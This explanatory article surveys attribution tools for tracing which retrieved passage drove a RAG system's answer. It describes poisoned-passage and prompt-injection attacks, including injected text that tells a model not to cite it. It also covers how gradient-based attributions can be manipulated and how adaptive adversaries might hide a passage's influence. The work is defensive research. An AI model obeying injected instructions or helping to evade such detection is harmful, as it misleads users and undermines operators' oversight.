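# Can attribution tools show which retrieved passage drove an answer when someone is trying to hide it?

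## How retrieved text reaches an answer, and what an attribution claims

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a large language model, which then writes the answer. Google Search with AI Overviews, Bing Copilot and Perplexity AI all work this way. RAG gives the model newer or more specialised facts than it learned in training, and it lets readers check an answer against its sources. But anyone who can publish a web page or edit a wiki may also be able to change the answers other people receive. Attribution tools score how much each fetched document contributed to an answer, and one proposed use is finding documents that an adversary planted. However, an adversary who knows about the tool may write a document that changes the answer while keeping its own score low.

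### From a question to an answer

A standard RAG system works in two stages, described in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026). In the retrieval stage, an encoder turns the question and every text in a collection into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are about similar things. The system compares the question's vector with all the others and keeps the texts that match most closely, called passages. It usually keeps between five and fifty, from a collection that may hold millions of texts.

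In the generation stage the system pastes everything together and hands it to the model. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, write the step as a concatenation, with ⊕ for joining two texts end to end:

answer = LLM(instructions ⊕ passage 1 ⊕ passage 2 ⊕ … ⊕ passage *k* ⊕ question)

The operator's instructions and a stranger's web page therefore reach the model as one continuous text. The model reads that text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A passage can change these probabilities substantially without changing the answer's wording.

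Inside the model, each token has a vector of its own, which a series of layers rewrites. Every layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head blends information from earlier tokens into the token at hand. The attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one token gives another in this blending. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, give the standard formula. If the token at hand has a "query" vector *q*, and the *n* tokens it can draw on have "key" vectors *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, each with *d* entries, then the weight on token *j* is

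α_j = exp(q·h_j / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·h_i / √d)

The attention weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one passage's tokens leaves less for the others. A weight measures how much of one token's information enters another token's vector, in one head of one layer. It doesn't measure what later layers do with that information. Choudhary and colleagues build a defence on attention weights, but they describe the weights as a convenient proxy and don't claim that they measure causes.

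### Ten passages about a bridge

Suppose a user asks what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the system retrieves ten passages. Nine correctly give 1932. An adversary wrote the other, passage 7, to make the model answer 1937.

Researchers often test with these proportions. Choudhary and colleagues fetched ten passages per question and planted a single poisoned passage, meaning one that an adversary writes to make the model give a chosen answer. Some poisoned passages stated a falsehood, while others carried an instruction addressed to the model, a technique called prompt injection. With no defence in place, Llama 2, an older open model, gave the adversary's answer on 88.2% of one set of questions when the passage carried an instruction, but on only 17.2% of the same set when it stated a falsehood. For GPT-4o the two figures were 33.4% and 26.6%, and on another question set the false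 statements succeeded just 5.2% of the time. A single poisoned passage can therefore determine the answer despite nine honest ones, but it does not do so reliably.

The example assumes that the honest passages agree, an assumption Choudhary and colleagues also state openly. On a contested question, honest passages would disagree, so a passage that differed from the rest would be no cause for suspicion.

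### Supporting, citing and causing

Suppose the model answers "1937" and a tool attributes the answer to passage 7. This could mean that the passage supports the answer, or that it caused the model to produce it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers were using "attribution" for separate techniques, and proposed calling the first kind corroborative and the second contributive. They were mainly concerned with training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the distinction to the text in a model's context.

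Support is a relation between two pieces of text, so a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. A common test asks whether a reader could fairly say "according to this passage, the bridge opened in 1937". Passage 7 passes if it states the false date, but may fail if it only instructs the model what to answer and asserts nothing about the bridge. The test can also miss a passage that the model misread. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, the resulting false statement may have no supporting source, even though the misread passage produced it. Support also doesn't establish whether an answer is true. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct even when its citations fail to support it. An answer can also be supported and false, as "1937" is when passage 7 states that date.

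A citation is a marker such as "[7]" that the model writes into its answer, so it is more output from the system under suspicion. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested how easily citations can be misplaced in Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG. They took short phrases for which the model had cited one document, pasted each phrase into a different document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was one that the model had earlier judged relevant but not cited. The abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too strong, because the figure is how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase in the most favourable of three conditions. Nobody knows what the rate would be in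 ordinary use. The prompt also had the model draft its answer without citations before producing a version with them, which gave it ample opportunity to add sources after the fact.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the mechanism. They ran it once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal activations from one run into the other, and watched whether the model became more or less inclined to open a citation bracket. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the point where it produced the answer mattered less than they had expected. This is one small model on short sentences built to a single template, so it shows that citing can come apart from answering, without showing how often it does.

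Citations also have a simpler weakness, which is that an attacker who plants a passage can include an instruction not to cite it. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to cite the texts behind answers that poisoned passages had produced. On one question set, 88% of the texts it cited were poisoned, so most of its citations were correct. When each poisoned text also asked the model not to cite it, the figure fell to 50%.

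### Influence and faithfulness

That leaves causation. The usual way to give it a definite meaning is to ask what would have happened without the passage. The influence of a passage is how much the answer, or its probability, would change if the passage were absent. On a logarithmic scale, which suits probabilities that are products of many factors, it comes to

influence of passage *i* = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except *i*)

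If the model gives "1937" a probability of 0.80 with passage 7 in place and 0.02 without it, the influence of passage 7 is log(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. Removing one of the accurate passages would probably make "1937" a little more likely, which would give that passage a small negative influence on the wrong answer.

Now suppose the attack fails and the model answers "1932". Nine passages support that answer, so removing any one leaves eight that agree, and the model may well remember the date from training. Each of the nine therefore has an influence close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this the right outcome when the model answers from memory, because no part of the context should get credit if the model did not need it. A score near zero is more awkward when several passages could each have produced the answer, and an adversary can create that situation on purpose by planting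 more than one passage.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a cause. Van Dort and Heuss argue that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a document, because the text may look identical whether the model read the fact or remembered it. That is true of a single run, but removing a passage allows a comparison between two runs, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard as the natural check on any contributive attribution. The two views still differ when a model read "1932" in passage 2 but would have recalled it anyway. Passage 2 might count as a cause under an account of the internal computation, but it doesn't under the removal definition. The removal definition is more useful to someone hunting a poisoned passage, who wants to know whether the bad answer would have gone away without it.

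An attribution score is a tool's estimate of a passage's influence, and the attribution is faithful when the estimate matches the real influence. A plausible attribution can still be unfaithful. A tool that only counted the words a passage shares with the answer would rank passage 7 first for "1937" and convince most readers, even if the model had ignored passage 7 and made the date up. Wallat and colleagues suggest some conditions that a faithful citation should meet. Changing the relevant fact in the cited passage should change either the answer or how the model reaches it, for instance by making it rely on another source. Adding irrelevant passages should leave the credit where it was, provided the answer stays the same.

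### Who reads the scores, and when

For the bridge question, a tool returns ten numbers, and a person or program uses them to decide which passage to inspect or remove. This can happen at two quite different times.

Live screening checks answers as the system produces them, before anyone knows whether something is wrong. The filter of Choudhary and colleagues does this by dropping passages that attract unusual attention. Screening can slow the system and damage honest answers. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reduces both problems by checking less often. It guards AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a database, and it measures influence only when the agent is about to do something with serious consequences, such as sending a message or running code. If a piece of outside text influences that action more than the user's request does, the system cleans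 the text and makes the agent decide again.

Investigation starts from an answer already known to be bad. A user may have reported it, and *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a hypothetical feedback button for such reports. Fact-checking software may also have caught it, or a developer may have noticed it during testing. Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, give a real case with no adversary, in which Google's AI Overviews advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce because the model's context included a joke from Reddit. TracLLM took between about a minute and a half and eleven minutes per answer, depending on the material, which is too slow for a search engine but fine for investigating an answer afterward.

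Whoever runs the tool may also lack access to the model that wrote the answer. GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so Choudhary and colleagues computed attention weights with a surrogate, the open model Mistral-7B, reading the same text. The resulting scores describe how Mistral-7B responds to the passages, not how GPT-4o does. Kim and colleagues also use a smaller stand-in, and cite earlier findings that influence measured by removal agrees well between small models and models thirty times larger. Those findings are encouraging, but they do not establish that the agreement holds when someone is trying to break it.

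### What the adversary controls and knows

Tran and colleagues describe the most realistic attacker of a document collection as insert-only, meaning the attacker can add texts but can't read or delete existing ones. Such an attacker might get one or several passages into the ten. Most defences assume that poisoned passages stay in the minority. If six of the ten passages gave 1937, no method that relies on agreement among passages could identify which passages were poisoned without some outside source of truth.

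What an attacker knows is separate from what they can control. A black-box attacker can only send questions and see the responses. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. In AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has this full knowledge but can act only by inserting text. This assumption makes for a demanding test of a tool, but it is reasonable because anyone can download an open model and study it.

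Tran and colleagues also cover attackers who tamper with a retriever or a language model during training, so that a hidden trigger sets off bad behaviour later. This requires access to the training process, or a victim who installs a doctored model. The author of a retrieved passage can change the model's input but not its weights. So an experiment that retrains a model until its attribution scores mislead shows that misleading scores are possible, but not that someone could cause them by editing a web page.

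Finally, adversaries differ in whether they adapt to the detection tool. An ordinary poisoned passage has to be retrieved and then sway the model. An adaptive adversary knows the tool and also writes the passage to evade it. Many of the published detection figures come from tests against attackers who didn't take the tool into account, and success in those tests is weak evidence that the tool would work against adaptive adversaries.

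### How researchers keep score

Precision is the share of flagged passages that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned passages that the tool flags. If a tool flags passages 3 and 7 in the bridge example, its precision is one half and its recall is 1. The false positive rate is the share of clean passages that the tool flags, which is one in nine here.

Precision scores need careful reading because many experiments require the tool to name a fixed number of passages. TracLLM names five by default. In a test with one poisoned text per question, its precision was 0.18 out of a possible 0.20, and its recall was 0.92.

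How much harm a false positive does depends on the setting. Choudhary and colleagues set their threshold to miss fewer poisoned passages, even though this flags more clean ones, because losing a few clean passages rarely matters when most of the rest are clean too. That is true for the bridge question, but it would not be if only one honest passage held the answer. In live use, the value of a flag also depends on how rare poisoning is.

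Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the model gives the adversary's answer. It depends on the experimental set-up and generalizes poorly to others. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early and influential attack, reached 97% on a standard question set by adding five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468. The same attack succeeded half the time in the TracLLM tests, which used the same question set with three texts per question, fifty retrieved passages and Llama-3.1-8B.

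Researchers can also use the same measure to grade a tool, by comparing the rate before and after removing the passages the tool picked. On that question set, removing the five passages TracLLM picked lowered the rate from 50% to 7%. The baseline for comparison is 5%, because the model gave the adversary's wrong answer that often without any attack.

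## How the tools score a passage

A passage's influence is the difference between running the model with it and without it. The most direct tools therefore remove passages and run the model again. The number of runs needed can grow quickly, because passages can matter in combination and fifty passages have more than a quadrillion possible combinations. Some tools limit the number of runs by choosing carefully which removals to try. Others use attention weights or gradients from a single run, or ask the model which passages it used.

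Nearly all the tools hold the answer fixed instead of having the model write a new one each time. They feed the model its earlier answer, say "1937", and measure how probable that answer was or which parts of the input its tokens attended to.

### Removing one passage, or all but one

Write p(S) for the probability that the model gives the answer in question when its context contains only the passages in the set S. Leave-one-out applies the definition of influence directly:

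leave-one-out score of passage *i* = p(all passages) − p(all passages except *i*)

Taking logarithms first would change the scores but not their order. The tool needs one extra run per passage. A mirror-image tool keeps one passage and removes all the others:

single-passage score of passage *i* = p(passage *i* alone)

This also takes one run per passage, but the runs are much shorter because each contains only one passage.

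Both tools test a passage in only one setting, with everything else present or with nothing else present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, covers the settings in between. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the answer's probability changes when passage *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

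Shapley value of passage *i* = average over orders of [p(earlier passages and *i*) − p(earlier passages)]

With more than a handful of passages nobody can try every order, so in practice the tools sample a few.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the three compare. Suppose the system fetched only three passages about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Passages 1 and 2 correctly say 1932, and passage 7 is the poisoned one. The model gives "1937" these probabilities:

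| Passages in the context | Probability of "1937" |
|---|---|
| None, or any without passage 7 | 0.02 |
| Passage 7 alone | 0.95 |
| Passage 7 with either 1 or 2 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Leave-one-out gives passage 7 a score of 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. Removing passage 1 raises the probability of "1937" to 0.86, so passage 1 scores −0.06, and so does passage 2. Single-passage scores are 0.95 for passage 7 and 0.02 for each of the others. The Shapley value for passage 7 is the average of what it adds when it comes first (0.93), second (0.84) and third (0.78), which is 0.85. Passages 1 and 2 get about −0.035 each. Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, which here is 0.78, the rise from 0.02 with no passages to 0.80 with all three.

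All three tools rank passage 7 first. Their results differ when several passages could each produce "1937". Leave-one-out then gives each of those passages a low score, because removing one leaves the others in place.

A recent variant of leave-one-out looks at more than the probability of the answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and, at each token of the answer, compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after. Their tool, ARC-JSD, measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and at most log 2 when they don't overlap at all. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

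JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all possible tokens. A sentence's score is the total over the tokens of the answer. The divergence has no sign, so a sentence that pushed the model away from its answer can score as high as one that pushed it toward the answer. On ordinary questions with no adversary, Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD picked the right sentence about 10.7% more often than earlier tools, on average. However, the "right" sentence was the one that the dataset's labels marked as containing the evidence. The comparison therefore rewards finding support, which usually coincides with influence on honest questions but need not when someone has planted a text.

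### Fitting a model to random removals

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates which parts of the context mattered by removing many of them at once, at random. It runs the language model on 32 to 256 versions of the context, keeping each part with probability one half, and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear model in which each part that is present adds a fixed amount to a total.

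The total doesn't predict the probability itself. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, and a sum can, so ContextCite predicts the log-odds (or logit), which has no such limits:

log[ p(S) / (1 − p(S)) ] ≈ *b* + sum of *w_i* over the passages *i* in S

The constant *b* is the prediction for an empty context, and *w_i* is the attribution score of passage *i*. ContextCite chooses the weights with the lasso, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero.

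The bridge example has only eight possible contexts, so a tool could try them all. An ordinary least-squares fit to the log-odds gives passage 7 a weight of about 5.9 and passages 1 and 2 about −0.4 each. The penalty would pull these weights slightly toward zero. The weights are on a different scale from the Shapley values, so only the rankings can be compared.

Real contexts have more parts than the method makes removals, so it works only if most parts don't matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by removing sentences one at a time from Wikipedia articles that averaged 103 sentences. For 95% of the statements they examined, six or fewer sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough to pick out the two important sentences among 98. Removing both sentences had nearly the same effect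 as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which is what a linear model assumes. The assumption fails when one passage matters only alongside another, or when either of two passages would be enough.

ContextCite normally scores sentences, but the same procedure works for whole passages. The ContextCite paper also tests it on prompt injection, with a single injected text per context. The main text reports that ContextCite ranked the injection first more than 95% of the time, but the appendix shows lower rates on one model. On Llama-3-8B, it ranked the injection first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten injections and 85% of machine-optimised ones, with only about twenty cases of each. In one of the misses, the injection changed a detail of an otherwise ordinary answer, so most of the answer still depended on the original text.

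### Searching by halves

TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, is designed to use fewer removals. It scores groups of passages, discards the low-scoring groups and examines the rest in more detail.

If TracLLM must name five passages out of fifty, it repeatedly halves the set until it has more than five groups, in this case eight groups of six or seven passages. It scores each group as if it were one long passage, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in two, which gives ten groups of three or four passages. It repeats these steps until five single passages remain, which takes four rounds of scoring and never requires comparing more than ten groups at a time.

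Any removal tool can supply the scores. By default, TracLLM runs the search three times, once each with single-passage scores, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values from twenty random orders. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, because they tend to be small, and gives each passage the highest of its three results. A passage therefore needs a high score from only one of the three tools. The Shapley step averages only the largest 20% of the changes a passage produced, while the textbook version averages all of them. Wang and colleagues reason that a passage may matter only after another passage has been added, and that averaging over all orders would dilute the effect. In one test with five poisoned texts, this change raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90.

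The search saves more time as contexts get longer. With fifty passages, TracLLM took 135 seconds per answer, while computing plain Shapley values from twenty orders took 282 seconds and was about as accurate. At 40,000 words, Shapley took eighteen times as long, but that estimate comes from a single example. An early round of any such search could discard the group containing the passage that drove the answer, though Wang and colleagues prove that this can't happen in two idealised cases.

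When a model's owner doesn't reveal probabilities, TracLLM can have the model write a new answer after each removal and measure how many words and phrases the new answer shares with the original.

### Reading attention weights

An attention tool puts the instructions, passages, question and answer through the model once and collects the weights that the answer's tokens gave to each passage's tokens. The simplest score is a plain average. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer, an answer of *m* tokens and a passage of *n* tokens, it is

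average attention of passage *i* = [1 / (L · H · *m* · *n*)] × sum of all weights from answer tokens to tokens of passage *i*

Some versions don't divide by *n*, so longer passages tend to score higher. In versions that do, a passage's unimportant words lower its score.

Averaging treats every head alike, although heads do different things. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, illustrate this with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. When Phi-3.5-mini answered, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the lengths of the three field goals, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. The three authors' tool, AT2, therefore learns how much to trust each head:

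AT2 score of passage *i* = sum over heads *h* of θ_h × (attention that the answer gives passage *i* in head *h*)

To learn the coefficients θ, AT2 removes random parts of the context 32 times for each of 2,000 example answers and adjusts θ until the summed scores of the remaining parts track the log-odds of the answer. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but is only done once per model. AT2 can then score a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, whereas ContextCite has to fit new weights for every answer.

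To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring parts of the context and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each answer using many removals, and better than average attention and gradients. Average attention was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini. In an earlier comparison in the ContextCite paper, attention also varied by model, nearly matching ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but falling far behind on Phi-3-mini. Anyone who relies on average attention therefore has to check it on the model they are using.

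AttnTrace also treats all heads equally, but it averages only the five tokens in a passage that receive the most attention. Wang and colleagues noticed that a passage's attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect the meaning of a sentence, and that the weights on other tokens are mostly noise.

Its second change deals with several poisoned passages competing for the same attention. Five passages that all say "1937" may each receive only a modest share. AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the passages, computes the scores within that smaller context, and repeats this thirty times:

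AttnTrace score of passage *i* = (1/30) × sum, over the subsets containing *i*, of the average attention on its five most attended tokens

With five poisoned passages among fifty, a subset of twenty contains two of them on average, so each competes with fewer of the others. The formula always divides by thirty, even though a typical passage appears in only about twelve subsets. A passage that happens to appear in fifteen therefore gets a higher score by chance. Dividing by the number of appearances would avoid this.

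### Following the gradient

A gradient says how fast the answer's probability would change if someone nudged the input very slightly. Words can't change slightly, but the vectors that represent them can. The usual gradient tool computes, for every token *t* in a passage, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that token's input vector *e_t*, and adds up the sizes:

gradient score of passage *i* = sum over tokens *t* in passage *i* of ‖∂ log p(answer) / ∂*e_t*‖₁

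The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Some versions use the probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies all the scores for an answer by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the scores for every passage at once.

Because the tool uses absolute values, a passage's score doesn't show whether the passage made the answer more or less likely. A correct passage that makes the model more likely to answer "1932" could get a large score for the answer "1937", because a small change to its words would also change the probability of "1937". The tool also sums over tokens, so long passages tend to score higher.

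A gradient can also be zero where a larger change would matter, much as the ground is level at the top of a hill. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address this with second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. HETA scores a token by multiplying an attention-based term by a weighted sum of the second-derivative term and the change in the model's predictions when the tool masks the token. The masking makes HETA partly a removal test. Pramanik and colleagues report that it beats ContextCite and eight other tools at assigning credit to the half of a text that contains the answer. But the metric, as they define it, can't exceed 1 for a tool with non-negative scores like HETA's, and they report values as high as 5.10. The size of HETA's lead means little until someone explains the discrepancy. They also did not test HETA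 on poisoned passages.

### Asking the model

Self-citation uses the model's own ranking of the passages instead of a formula. The tool numbers the passages, shows the model the question and the answer it gave, and asks it to list the passages that led to the answer, most important first. The model replies in about a second for fifty retrieved passages, and the method works on any model that accepts text.

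The list, like the citations a model writes into an answer, may not reflect how the model produced that answer. The accuracy of self-citation also varies widely between models, even those of similar size.

### Accuracy against adversaries who do not adapt

Wang and colleagues compared most of these tools on Llama-3.1-8B in the TracLLM paper, then added three attention tools to the comparison in the AttnTrace paper. The adversaries wrote texts to change the answer but did not try to lower the texts' attribution scores. Every tool had to return five passages.

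The HotpotQA column covers questions that require facts from more than one document. For each of 100 questions, the researchers used the PoisonedRAG attack to add five false texts to a collection of about 5.2 million, and the system retrieved fifty passages. Random guessing would give a precision of about 0.10. The MuSiQue column covers prompt injection in documents of about 11,000 words. The researchers inserted an instruction at five random places in each document and cut the document into 100-word passages. Random guessing would give a precision of about 0.05. Times are in seconds per answer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.

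| Tool | HotpotQA precision | HotpotQA time | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Self-citation | 0.68 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 27.1 | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Single passage alone | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 145.5 | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.74 | 170.2 | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135.3 | 0.94 | 403.7 |
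| Average attention | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.99 | 21.7 |

On HotpotQA, recall equals precision because there were five passages to find and the tools named five. On MuSiQue, an inserted instruction could be split across two passages, which left about six to find. As a result, even AttnTrace had a recall of only 0.81.

Gradients did little better than chance on MuSiQue. They also scored only 0.11 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that the researchers poisoned in the same way as HotpotQA. Their score of 0.33 on HotpotQA therefore looks like the exception.

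The single-passage tool scored within 0.03 of TracLLM on HotpotQA in about a sixtieth of the time, and the two tied on MuSiQue. But these tests favor the single-passage tool, because each planted text could usually produce the answer by itself. With one poisoned text per question, TracLLM found that text 92% of the time and the single-passage tool found it 78% of the time, averaged over three question sets. The single-passage tool does far worse when the answer depends on two texts together.

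The figures for Shapley values and ContextCite depend on how much computing the researchers allowed. On MuSiQue, they gave Shapley only five random orders so that it would use about as much computing as TracLLM. With twenty orders, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.95, but each answer took about half an hour. They ran ContextCite with 500 removals instead of its usual 64, so its times in the table are much longer than a typical user would see.

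AT2 beat average attention on prompt injection but lost to it on all three question sets with false texts. This counts against the claim by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that the learned coefficients hold up well across different kinds of training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that different tasks may rely on different attention heads. Passage length may also contribute, since AT2 sums attention over a passage's tokens, while average attention divides by the number of tokens.

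The evidence that AttnTrace outperforms other tools on poisoned passages comes from the group that built it, at Pennsylvania State University. The same group built TracLLM and ran both comparisons. For the tools that appear in both papers, the HotpotQA and MuSiQue figures are identical, including the running times, so the second paper does not replicate the first. The groups behind AT2 and ARC-JSD ran independent comparisons, but they used questions without poisoned passages and measured success differently.

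The ranking also changes with the model. On Qwen-2-7B, another small open model, self-citation reached 0.92 on HotpotQA and beat TracLLM's 0.89, while gradients fell to 0.03 and AttnTrace rose to 0.99. Wang and colleagues also tested two tools designed for RAG, and both did slightly better than AttnTrace on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. RAGForensics, the method from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a precision of 0.98, and RAGOrigin reached 0.97 in about four seconds.

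Precision in these tests also differs from faithfulness. The researchers counted a passage as a correct find if they had planted it, whether or not it influenced the answer. If any one of five poisoned passages would have been enough to produce "1937", a tool that gives all five a low score measures their influence correctly but still does badly in the table. An investigator who wants to clean up a collection would prefer a tool that finds all five.

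A more direct test of a tool's usefulness is to remove the passages it names and check whether the bad answer goes away. Wang and colleagues ran this test with AttnTrace on several closed models, using Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate. On Natural Questions with three poisoned texts per question, GPT-5 gave the adversary's answer 42% of the time. After they removed the five passages that AttnTrace named, the rate fell to 4%, the same as with no attack. Attention weights from a small open model were good enough to fix a much larger closed model's answers, at least when the adversary wasn't trying to mislead the surrogate.

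## The case against gradient attributions

Gradient scores did poorly in those comparisons even though the adversaries weren't trying to lower them. Critics also claim that someone who controls the input can change a gradient attribution almost at will without changing the model's prediction. If so, the scores depend partly on input details that don't affect the answer, and an adversary might exploit them to keep a passage's score low. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes this kind of manipulation as well documented. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers.

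### Same label, different map

An image classifier scores each possible label for a picture, such as "dog". A gradient tool scores each pixel, usually drawing the scores as a heat map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, called such maps fragile if an imperceptible change to the picture could make the map very different without changing the label. They took 512 photos from ImageNet, a large public collection, that SqueezeNet, a small network, had labelled correctly. Knowing the network's weights, they changed each pixel's value by at most a small amount, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

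They then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. Random noise of that size left less than 30% of them in common, on average, for all three attribution methods. Deliberate changes altered the attributions far more, without changing the labels or significantly affecting the network's confidence. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

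The figure for random noise is less worrying than it looks. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that the noise disturbed small areas of the map but left its overall shape mostly intact. A tool that scores passages adds up the token scores in each one, so shifts in credit between neighbouring tokens would largely cancel out. The deliberate changes are more worrying because they could move the centre of the map.

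Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They altered a dog photo so that its map matched that of a cat photo, and they made another map spell out that the explanation was manipulated. They tested 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard classifier whose weights they knew. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the list of class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

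One of the six methods was integrated gradients, which Ghorbani and colleagues had found the hardest to manipulate. It averages the slope along a straight line from a blank input *b* to the real input *x*, where a plain gradient measures the slope only at *x*:

integrated gradient of feature *i* = (*x_i* − *b_i*) × average of ∂f/∂*x_i* along the line from *b* to *x*

The scores add up to the difference between the output for *x* and the output for *b*, so their total reflects a large, real change in the input. But this doesn't determine how the total is divided among the pixels, and Dombrowski and colleagues were able to manipulate these maps too.

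### Why the slope can turn when the output hardly moves

A function of two variables is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the probability of the answer "1937" depended on one number *a* taken from passage 1 and one number *b* taken from passage 7:

f(*a*, *b*) = 0.80 + 100*ab*

The slope in *a* is 100*b*, and the slope in *b* is 100*a*.

| *a* (passage 1) | *b* (passage 7) | Output | Slope in *a* | Slope in *b* |
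|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.8025 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |

A gradient tool attributes the output entirely to passage 7 in the top row and entirely to passage 1 in the bottom row, although neither number changed by more than 0.01 and the output changed by no more than 0.0025.

The large coefficient is responsible. Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes, and for a function of many variables it takes a whole table of second derivatives, the Hessian *H*, to describe it. If the input changes by a small amount δ, then

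slope at (*x* + δ) − slope at *x* ≈ *H*δ

In the example, *H* has zeros on its diagonal and 100 in its other two entries. The step from the table's top row to its bottom row is δ = (−0.01, 0.01), so the slopes change by (1, −1), as the table shows. If the coefficient were 1, the same step would change each slope by only 0.01.

An adversary who wants to change the map therefore looks for a direction in which the slopes change quickly but the output doesn't. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers, so there are many directions to choose from. Ghorbani and colleagues showed for a simple model that the possible change to the map grows with the number of inputs. They also found that the direction that disturbs the map most can be at right angles to the one that disturbs the prediction most. A linear model would be immune because its slopes are the same everywhere.

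Dombrowski and colleagues turned the idea into a bound. They considered the surface made up of all the inputs that give the same output, and proved that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature of the surface × distance travelled along the surface

Two images that look nearly identical can be far apart along a crumpled surface, so the right-hand side can be large even for an invisible change. Many image networks also use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the surface has sharp creases where the curvature has no limit.

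### Misleading gradients in language models

Someone who can alter a language model can also change its gradients while leaving its predictions almost the same. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, a different team from the one behind TracLLM, modified classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, so that their gradients pointed at irrelevant words. The modified and original models agreed 99% of the time on whether a film review was positive. But the plain gradient ranked the first word of the review as the most important in 99.5% of cases, up from 8.3%. With integrated gradients, the figure rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, although a stronger version of the modification raised it to 47.8%.

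*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to doubt gradient attributions. Realistic inputs occupy a thin surface inside the space of all possible inputs. Whoever trains the model can choose its gradients in the directions that lead off this surface without changing any of its outputs on the surface.

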